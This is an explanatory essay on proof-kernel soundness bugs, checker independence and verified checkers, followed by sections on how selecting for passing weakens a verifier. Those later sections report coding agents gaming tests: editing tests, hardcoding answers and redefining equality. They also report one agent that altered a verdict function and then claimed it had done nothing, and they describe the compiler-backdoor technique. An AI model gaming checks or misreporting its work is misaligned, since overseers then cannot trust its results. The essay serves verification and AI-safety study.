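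People who test a kernel therefore try to prove False. In an AI-assisted search in 2026, Stérin found seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. According to *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, developers had previously found about one critical bug a year in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Seven proofs from one search is a lot by that standard, even if some of them exploit the same fault. Other people found several bugs in Lean's kernel that summer, so the lack of such a proof in Stérin's search doesn't show that the kernel was free of bugs.

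When a bug is found in a kernel, any earlier proof that doesn't rely on the bug is still valid. Nobody can tell by reading 17 million lines whether a proof relies on it, but anyone who kept the certificate can run the certificate again on the repaired kernel.

### Lean's bugs in the summer of 2026

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit the bug, an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram (a program that runs inside Lean and writes Lean code), which already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that compares a proof with a challenge file, because Comparator exports the proof and checks it elsewhere.

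The Collatz bug was worse. Lean's developers explain in a post-mortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. The part of Lean that processes ordinary code does make this check, so Kumar's code had to send the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour later. According to Lean's notice of the repair (2026), this bug could get past Comparator too.

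The developers then searched the kernel for more bugs. Lean's August release notes (2026) list twelve repairs and improvements. Five concern definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a sixth concerns a possible one. Two of the five bugs, Kumar's and one other, could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

The security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a different kind of fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that, for many functions, Lean has both a logical definition for use in proofs and faster compiled code. For one function that handles text, the two gave different answers on an unusual input. The proof combined both answers into a contradiction, using a command that lets a proof step rely on the result of compiled code.

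The kernel made no mistake. The command adds an axiom that the compiled code's answer is correct, which puts the compiler in the trusted base, and Lean includes this axiom in the list it prints for the theorem. The list for Alpöge's proof contains no such axiom. The company had found the mismatch while trying out a new way for GPT-5.6 to review code. About three hours after the report, Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error that caused the mismatch, and they removed the remaining difference between the two versions within five days.

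People found all three faults with help from AI, and de Moura expects more. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes his comment on the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening". People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant, according to its creator, Lawrence Paulson. He writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that, for all he knows, somebody will find a monstrous one tomorrow.

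More bugs may have been found only because more people and models are looking, so the count doesn't show that kernels have become worse, or how many bugs remain. An hour is a very quick repair, but it's counted from when somebody reports the bug, and a person who finds one can keep it secret.

### What independence means

The usual remedy is to run a second checker. How much this helps depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes. Two checkers, A and B, are independent if learning that A is wrong about a proof makes it no more likely that B is wrong about it too. In general,

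P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong).

Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the bad proofs it receives.

| How A and B are related | Chance that B is wrong if A is | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| They share a tenth of their errors | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| B is a copy of A | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

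Sharing only a tenth of their errors makes the pair a hundred times less reliable than independence would suggest.

Programs that people write separately still share errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together. On a million random inputs, every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. In the worst cases, eight programs failed on the same input. The students tended to go wrong on the same difficult parts of the problem, even when their code looked quite different.

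The same thing happens with proof checkers. Joachim Breitner runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean. It had five checkers in February, according to Breitner (2026), and 36 entries by late November. The site gives each entry 97 invalid proofs, among other tests. Nine entries wrongly accept at least one, and six of the nine accept the same one. Judging by their names, those six include two pairs of variants, so it is safer to count four separate projects, which is still a lot to share the same error.

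One of the four is a kernel that an AI agent wrote entirely by itself in Vow, a new programming language for AI agents. Its Lean Kernel Arena page, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, describes it as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but also lists two invalid proofs that it accepts.

Lean's official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche accept none of the 97. This is good evidence that they avoid known errors, but weaker evidence about unknown ones, because anyone can download most of the tests and fix a checker until it passes them.

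Checkers can share errors for several reasons. Programmers copy code. For example, lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it handled such definitions with code translated directly from the official kernel. Programmers may also lack a complete description of the rules. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) describes the theory behind Lean as "not yet completely understood", so someone who writes a second kernel will sometimes have to look at what the original does. The arena's maintainers have not fixed a right answer for 30 corner cases, and the checkers disagree on many of them. Checkers that read the same exported file also all rely on the program that produced it.

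### When somebody searches for a proof that passes both

The probabilities in the table are for bad proofs that turn up by chance, but Kumar built his on purpose. Someone who does this can succeed if there is any bad proof that passes both checkers and they are able to find it. It hardly matters to them whether the two checkers jointly accept one bad proof in a million or one in a trillion.

The Collatz case shows that a bad proof can pass two checkers even if they have different bugs. nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it only a week before Kumar's proof. The proof got past both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda that didn't yet have the fix.

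Two unrelated bugs can't always be combined like this. A checker rejects the whole proof if it rejects a single step, so a step that nanoda wrongly accepts is useless if the official kernel rejects it. Kumar could combine these bugs because the kernel never inspected one piece of the definition, which let him put something there that nanoda would wrongly accept.

According to the post-mortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs at about that time.

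A second checker is still worth running because the searcher then needs a bug in each checker that the same proof can exploit, and has to use both before anybody repairs either. Lean's developers conclude that independent checking works as long as people keep both programs up to date. In slides from June, Lean's developers (2026) also argue that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone, since at least one kernel must be wrong. This argument doesn't require multiplying any probabilities. But a proof that both kernels wrongly accept produces no disagreement, so comparing their results won't reveal the error.

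### Checkers with proofs of their own

People can prove that a checker is correct instead of comparing it with other checkers. The most complete example is Candle, which CakeML, the project behind it, describes as a fully verified clone of the proof assistant HOL Light. Its developers include Kumar, who published the Collatz "disproof" as part of the launch of a company that uses Candle.

*Verified proof checking for higher-order logic* (Abrahamsson, 2020) presents an earlier checker from the same line of work, with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. The checker is compiled with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has also been proved correct. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* explains that the guarantee therefore extends to the machine code. However, Candle can't replace Lean's kernel, because it checks proofs in higher-order logic, whose rules differ from Lean's.

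*Lean4Lean* (2024), by Mario Carneiro, presents a checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The paper also reports proofs that parts of the checker are correct, and work on those proofs exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But lean4lean still had the Collatz bug two years later. Its developers had not yet finished verifying how it handles the definitions that Kumar exploited, so the bug was in a part that the proofs didn't cover, like most of the bugs in CompCert.

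Coq has a similar checker. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a checker for Coq's kernel, leaving out three of its features, and proves in Coq that the checker accepts exactly what the formal rules allow.

These proofs show that the program follows the rules of the logic, but not that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a proof of False. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can do basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Coq could prove that everything its kernel accepts is true, it could also prove that the kernel never accepts False, and therefore that Coq is consistent. So Coq can prove that its kernel accepts only true statements only if Coq is inconsistent, in which case it can prove everything.

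Mathematicians get around this by using a stronger system. Carneiro showed that the rules of an earlier version of Lean are consistent if a certain extension of ordinary set theory is. The extension adds inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory can't prove they exist. In practice, mathematicians trust the extended theory because nobody has found a contradiction in it after decades of work.

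This limit is much less worrying than it sounds. The post-mortem describes the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's theory. Hulin's bug was also in the kernel's code. Verified checkers rule out such errors, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent us from proving that a program follows a given set of rules.

A checker's acceptance of a proof of its own correctness is weak evidence that it is correct, since a checker that accepts everything would accept that proof too. Acceptance by someone else's checker is stronger evidence. The largest tests in the arena are exports of whole Lean projects, including con-leche, a checker that comes with a correctness proof. con-leche accepts this export, but the stronger evidence is that nanoda and Lean's official kernel accept it too.

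### AI agents that build verified checkers

Writing a verified checker used to take experts years. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the proofs and code, and people reviewed only the specifications.

The checkers are for solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. If a solver finds one, anybody can check it. If it reports that there isn't one, nobody can tell whether it is right unless it also provides a certificate. Philipp's example has four conditions on two statements, x and y:

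1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false, so x must be true. But then condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, so no values of x and y satisfy all four conditions. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

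For almost every certificate format, agents wrote one checker in Isabelle together with a soundness proof. Separate agents wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. Philipp notes that the two checkers are not fully independent, because the agents who worked on the Rust version read the Isabelle definitions. Agents built on the same few models may also find the same things difficult, as the students did in 1986.

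Verus relies on z3, one of the solvers that the checkers are supposed to make it unnecessary to trust. Philipp therefore had z3 produce certificates for all 3,726 of its answers about 20 programs, including the fast checkers, and the new checkers accepted every certificate. The soundness proofs of the Isabelle checkers depend on Isabelle's kernel and not on z3, so this isn't viciously circular.

The system found soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3. It also had plenty of faults of its own:

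- Four out of six independent reviews rejected one specification. The agents' own tests had reported complete success every time. In one version, two parts of the system read the same symbol differently, and a reviewer used this to get a false result certified.
- Someone could have swapped the commands that report success and failure in one checker, and Verus would still have accepted the program, even though it printed "verified" on every rejection.
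- Fifteen out of 18 errors that reviewers deliberately introduced into one parser got past the agents' tests, and three of these could have led to false results.

Philipp has since repaired these. He also planted errors to see which parts of the system would catch them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but several of the tools meant to stop agents from weakening the specifications or tests let some errors through. He had earlier tried using AI agents as attackers, but most refused. One altered the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing.

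These results support the verified parts and show how much depends on everything around them. Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, part of Verus and the specifications are still in the trusted base. All 20 programs came from Philipp or the agents, so the results don't show how well the system would do on other people's code.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A verified checker usually needs a compiler, and Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in any source code. A dishonest programmer makes two changes to a compiler. The first makes it add a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The second makes it add both changes whenever it compiles the compiler itself. The programmer compiles this version and then deletes the changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source will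 find nothing wrong, but the compiled compiler will still add both changes to any new version of itself that it compiles.

If the target is a kernel instead of a login program, the compiler could make the kernel accept the attacker's false proofs. In a chat about lean4lean, Vincent Beffara asked if anyone wanted to try this in Lean (Beffara, Carneiro and Breitner, 2023). The question is natural because much of Lean, including its compiler, is written in Lean.

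David A. Wheeler replied in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). He assumes that someone has the compiler's source code and a second compiler from elsewhere.

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, byte by byte, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

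If the source code is clean and the compilers always give the same output for the same input, the two files should be identical. If the suspect compiler has been adding something, they will differ. The second compiler can be slow and full of bugs that don't affect this test. It can even have its own back door, as long as that back door doesn't tamper with this compiler in the same way.

Wheeler's method can show that a compiled program matches its source code, though not that the source code is right. Candle's proof covers its machine code, so a corrupted compiler can't make that code differ from what was proved, but someone still had to check the proof on a computer. The checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena offer a rougher kind of protection. They are written in 14 languages, including COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and one, con-agua, is written directly in assembly language. An attacker would have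 to corrupt many different compilers to get one false proof past all the checkers.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on how long a false proof could fool experts. The pessimist wins if all of this happens within a year:

- Somebody publishes a Lean proof by an AI system that is supposed to settle a significant question.
- The proof passes Comparator.
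- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- They still need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because of a subtle misformalisation.

The pessimist works on computer security and formal verification. He expects AI companies to train models heavily on proving theorems in Lean, because a machine can score the results. Models trained this way often learn to cheat, and he sees no reason Lean would be an exception. He also thinks models will soon be able to hide the cheating from people who review the proofs.

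The optimist writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living. He agrees that more soundness bugs will come and that AI systems will exploit them, but he bets the other way because he thinks using a bug is much easier than hiding it. If someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code and compiles it, Lean reports an error at once. Programmers can automate this test for every definition in a proof. They can also work on an exported copy, which can't interfere with their tools. Code that interferes with Lean's checks usually has to use a few conspicuous commands, which a text search can find.

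The Collatz case partly supports him, since people who looked at Kumar's code could see the cheat. But they had good reason to suspect a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture that most mathematicians believe. A false proof of something everybody expects to be true would attract much less suspicion. The optimist himself worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, since AI systems can easily produce a hundred million lines.

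The pessimist's best chance is probably a misformalisation. The optimist admits he has thought less about these, and his tests for exploits wouldn't find one, because every definition would compile and every kernel would correctly accept the proof. Experts would have to notice, in thousands of lines of new code, a definition that doesn't mean what its name suggests, and 48 hours is not long for that.

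Under these terms, the optimist wins even in the worst case, when a false proof is so convincing that nobody finds the flaw before the year ends.

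## What happens when candidates are selected for passing

The pessimist in that bet worried about training. A company generates many candidates, keeps the ones a checker accepts, and trains the model to produce more like them. This selection can make a pass much weaker evidence that a candidate is right than it seems, depending on how many candidates were right to begin with and how often the checker accepts wrong ones.

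### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a share c of the candidates is correct, and the checker accepts all of these. It also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, which is its false acceptance rate. The correct share among the candidates that pass is then

c / (c + (1 − c)f).

A checker with f = 0.1% accepts only one wrong candidate in a thousand. That sounds reliable, but how much a pass is worth still depends heavily on c:

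| Correct share of all candidates (c) | Correct share of those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

The last row might describe an AI system that attempts a very hard problem ten million times. About 100 attempts are correct, and about 10,000 wrong ones also pass.

The obvious response to a failed attempt is to try again. One attempt passes with probability p = c + (1 − c)f, so at least one of k independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the last row, p is about 0.1%, so a single attempt will probably fail, but 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a pass. The attempt that passes still has only a 1% chance of being correct, because the correct share doesn't depend on k.

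Across many problems, retrying can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose there are 100 easy problems, where half of all attempts are correct, and 100 hard ones, where c is 0.001%. With one attempt at each, about 50 easy problems and probably no hard ones get an accepted answer, and nearly all of those answers are right. With 10,000 attempts at each, all 200 problems get an accepted answer, but about 99 of those answers are wrong.

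### Why f depends on the candidates

Suppose a checker tests programs that are meant to recognise prime numbers by running each one on the same ten numbers, and accepts a program if all ten answers are right. A program that guesses at random passes with probability 1/1,024, so f is about 0.1% if all the wrong candidates guess. A program that stores the ten answers and calls every other number "not prime" always passes. If all the wrong candidates are of this kind, f is 100%, even though the checker is the same.

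*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) gives the usual calculation for random tests. A program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes k tests with probability (1 − ε)^k. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 goes undetected in 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and it takes about 30,000 tests to bring this down to 5%. The calculation doesn't hold if someone chose the program for passing those particular tests, because a program that stores the answers will pass all 30,000.

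Training against a checker raises f. Suppose a company has a model with c = 1% and f = 0.1%, and trains it until everything it produces passes. If training makes every kind of accepted candidate more common by the same factor, 91% of the outputs will now be correct, up from 1%. The other 9% will be wrong but will also pass, so f is now 100% and running the same checker again can't find the errors. The share of correct outputs may also be lower than 91%, because storing the answers works on every problem, while a real solution works on only one.

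Finding such errors requires another checker that had no influence on the training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design with four language models and 1,461 programming problems. A leaky checker supplies the reward, and a strict one only audits the results. The difference between their pass rates shows roughly what share of programs passed because of the leak.

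### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising for a measure can separate it from the goal:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It equals the goal plus some error, so a high score is partly luck | A checker accepts programs that finish within a second. Some slow ones pass because the computer was less busy than usual |
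| Extremal | It tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | A model that scores answers learned from examples in which longer answers were better. It accepts answers that are far too long |
| Causal | It goes along with the goal for some other reason, so raising it doesn't help | Careful programmers write many tests and make few mistakes. A company starts to accept only programs with many tests, so careless programmers add more tests |
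| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits it | A contractor who gets paid when the tests pass writes a program that recognises the tests |

Several of these often occur together, but they need different remedies. Repeating the timed run would catch most of the lucky programs in the table but would not help with the contractor.

For the regressional variant there is an exact formula in the simplest case. Let X be a candidate's true quality and Z an independent error, both with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and an average of 0. The checker sees only the score X + Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version of the result, which is that a candidate with score s has an expected quality of

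s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error have the same variance, a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Someone who takes the score at face value will be disappointed. But a higher score still means higher expected quality, so choosing the top candidate remains the best policy.

This can change if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the scores are accurate except that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug and gets a random, enormous score. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will nearly always be good, on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Among 100,000 candidates, about ten trigger the bug, and the one with the largest random score wins. Its expected quality is only average, so the larger search produces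 a worse result on average than the smaller one.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. The law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's distribution, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

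### The "Verifier–Goodharting Floor"

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, propose a limit on the harm that an imperfect checker can do. They compare V, the distribution of outcomes according to the checker, with V*, the true distribution, and make three assumptions:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between V and V*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε.
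- Training optimises the average reward under V.
- The reward always lies between −C and C.

They correctly conclude that the average reward according to the checker differs from the true average by at most C√(2ε). The difference is at most 2C times the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that V and V* give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(ε/2). If C is 1 and ε is 0.01, the checker overstates the true average by at most about 0.14.

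The limit is useful only if ε is still small after training, and the first assumption is that it is. For the earlier model with c = 1% and f = 0.1%, suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Before training, the checker accepts 1.099% of the candidates and 1% are right, so ε is about 0.00005. After training, it accepts all of them and 91% are right, so ε is about 0.09, roughly 2,000 times as large. If the model had learned only to store answers, the checker would accept everything and nothing would be right, so ε would be infinite and the limit useless.

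Ding and Wang also infer that the gains from further training depend mainly on ε and not on scale. This doesn't follow, because their inequality gives only an upper bound on the difference. The difference could be zero, so the inequality can't establish a maximum for what training achieves.

### Two earlier experiments

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when people keep optimising for an imperfect score. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns to score answers roughly as people would. Collecting enough human judgements for the experiment would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and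 tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true one.

They tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the answers, and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both, the true score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-n it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model normally produces. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went up to 60,000. The test is a little less impressive than it sounds, because d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

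Normally distributed errors alone can't explain the fall, because the true score would keep rising under the formula for regression to the mean. Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant was the main cause, because the optimised answers became less and less like those the small model had learned from. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The researchers expected no adversarial effects from language models of the GPT-3 generation, but warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

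Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the effect of retrying in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a small set of tests and a later, much larger one. They used the small set as the checker and the large set as the standard for correctness. For most models, they generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the small set because the lists in those tests contained only whole numbers.

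A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models would have done worse than GPT-4o, then one of the best models, did with one. The researchers suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and write more fragile programs. But weaker models also have a lower c, which would produce part of the pattern even if every model had the same f.

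Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a correct program scores +1 and accepting a wrong one scores −4. It was five or fewer for each of the four models in this calculation, even if computing was free. Models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so programs that pass on later attempts come mostly from hard problems and are more often wrong. If the penalty for accepting a wrong program is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

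### Coding agents that pass the tests

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise programs with little supervision. They can often see the tests and can sometimes change them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents exploit this access in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises primes, while a test requires it to reject 7. No correct program can pass, so c is 0 and the pass rate is f.

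The models were instructed to follow the task description, stop if a test was faulty, and leave the tests unchanged. GPT-5 still passed 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short puzzles with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true, or counted calls to a function and changed its answer accordingly.

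The rates depended a great deal on how the researchers set up the task:

- On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest.
- Letting models submit several times raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%. It raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks.
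- When GPT-5 could stop and ask for human help, its rate of 54% fell to 9%.

These tasks were deliberately impossible, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. Three commercial agents wrote the test answers into their programs on 0.7%, 2.1% and 0% of clear problems. On ambiguous problems, where the tests rule out some reasonable solutions, the rates were 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%. These are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests there were very few ambiguous problems, but the difference between clear and ambiguous problems is large.

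The gap between passing tests and working correctly can be larger in longer programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as joining two database tables or grouping the results. Hidden tests used these features together, as the task description required.

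The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the worst cases, an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of test inputs and their expected outputs. Giving the agents more time to search did not reliably close the gap.

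Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad, because an agent can honestly build every feature and still fail to make the features work together. SpecBench therefore partly measures ability, while ImpossibleBench measures willingness to cheat. This difference may explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. Someone who relies on the visible tests will get a faulty program whether the agent cheated or lacked the ability.

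Small functions may be less of a problem. Amrollahi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write functions in Lean, then to prove each function that passed its tests right or wrong. Of the 382 that passed, the models proved 66 right and none wrong. They could not prove the other 316 right or wrong in up to 50 attempts each way. The failure to prove any of the 316 wrong is only weak evidence that they are right, because a model must find an input on which a function fails before it can prove the function wrong.

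A program can also do its job and still be rejected by the people who maintain the software. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by AI agents. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had actually adopted.

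Maintainers rejected some of the AI patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style, so the tests were wrong about fewer than half of the patches. Human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to do so. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

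METR's patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 with the help of software engineers. An agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and its patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. AI companies widely used the results to compare their models until OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, neither of which is that too many wrong patches passed.

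Some tests rejected correct patches. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

The other reason is that models had seen the answers. The project code and its history are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

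These faults make each other worse. The formula for the correct share assumes that every correct candidate passes. But if a test accepts only patches that use a particular unstated name, a model that remembers the name has a large advantage over one that only understands the problem. Choosing the highest-scoring model then selects partly for memory.

Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's audit examined only problems that had given a model trouble, yet it found about 82 flawed ones, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

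### Mortgage securities built for a rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies acted as checkers for mortgage securities, which pay investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Few investors examined the loans, and many relied on a rating from an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's. The banks that assembled the securities paid for the ratings. The agencies published their criteria and made versions of their models available to the banks, so a bank could try many combinations of loans and submit one that barely earned the top rating, triple-A.

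Riskier loans pay more interest, so a bank had a reason to prefer passing combinations whose risk the model understated. This is the adversarial variant, although a banker could follow the incentive without knowing where the model was wrong.

The models were especially poor at estimating how often loans would fail together. Banks bundled large numbers of low-rated mortgage bonds into new securities, and much of the result received a triple-A rating on the assumption that few of the bonds would fail at once. But the bonds all depended on house prices, so they could fail together, just as proof checkers that share the same errors can.

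The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. These figures don't show how much of the damage came from fitting securities to the models. The agencies also had a financial reason to be lenient, and many people who weren't trying to exploit anything underestimated how far house prices could fall. But a model that is wrong about one ordinary pool of loans in a thousand can be wrong about most of the pools a bank chooses with the model's help.

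### When the checker is exactly sound

An exactly sound proof checker has f = 0 for its formal statement. A candidate from any source passes only if the statement is true. The formula then gives a correct share of 100% for any c above 0, and retrying, training or a hostile search can't lower it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, to which the limits they describe don't apply. Amrollahi and colleagues want coding benchmarks to require proofs. Real kernels only come close to this ideal, because they sometimes have bugs that a search can find.

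Even with a perfect kernel, f is above 0 if we also count a proof as wrong when its formal statement doesn't mean what people think. Selection then favours errors in meaning instead of errors in soundness. Suppose an AI system translates 1,000 open problems into Lean and tries to prove them all. It translates 990 correctly and can prove one in a thousand of these. The other ten contain mistakes that make them easy, and the system can prove half of them. On average it will prove about one real theorem and five misformalised ones, so more than 80% of the accepted theorems will be misformalised even though only 1% of the translations were faulty. This can happen without any cheating, because the system is more likely to find proofs of easy statements.

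Even if someone else writes the formal statements beforehand, some of the effect remains, because the public hears mostly about the statements a prover manages to prove, and a disproportionate number of those will be easy because of a mistake in how they were written.

Match is also more likely to fail when people choose among verified programs for some other quality, such as speed. Suppose a company generates a million versions of a program, each with a valid proof that it works on a formal model of a processor, and keeps the fastest, but the model is wrong about one instruction. Most programmers would never use that instruction, so the error might do no harm for years. But if the instruction saves time, the fastest version will probably use it, and that program can fail on a real chip even though its proof is valid.

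## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Even a perfect kernel is useful only for claims that somebody can state formally and prove. Both steps are hard for a trained neural network. A programmer usually has a reason for each line of ordinary code, but nobody chooses a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs score well, so the developers can print out every parameter and still be unable to explain how the network works.

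A network of fixed size that labels digital images has finitely many possible inputs, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking it. A checker could in principle try every input, but there are far too many. If each pixel in a single 28 by 28 grey image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, that already gives up to 3^784 images, or about 10^374.

### Properties with and without a formal statement

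Researchers most often try to verify local robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input alters the label. Suppose a network gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest. For an image x₀ that it labels "cat" and a small number ε, local robustness is this statement:

For every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε, the score for "cat" is higher than the score for any other label.

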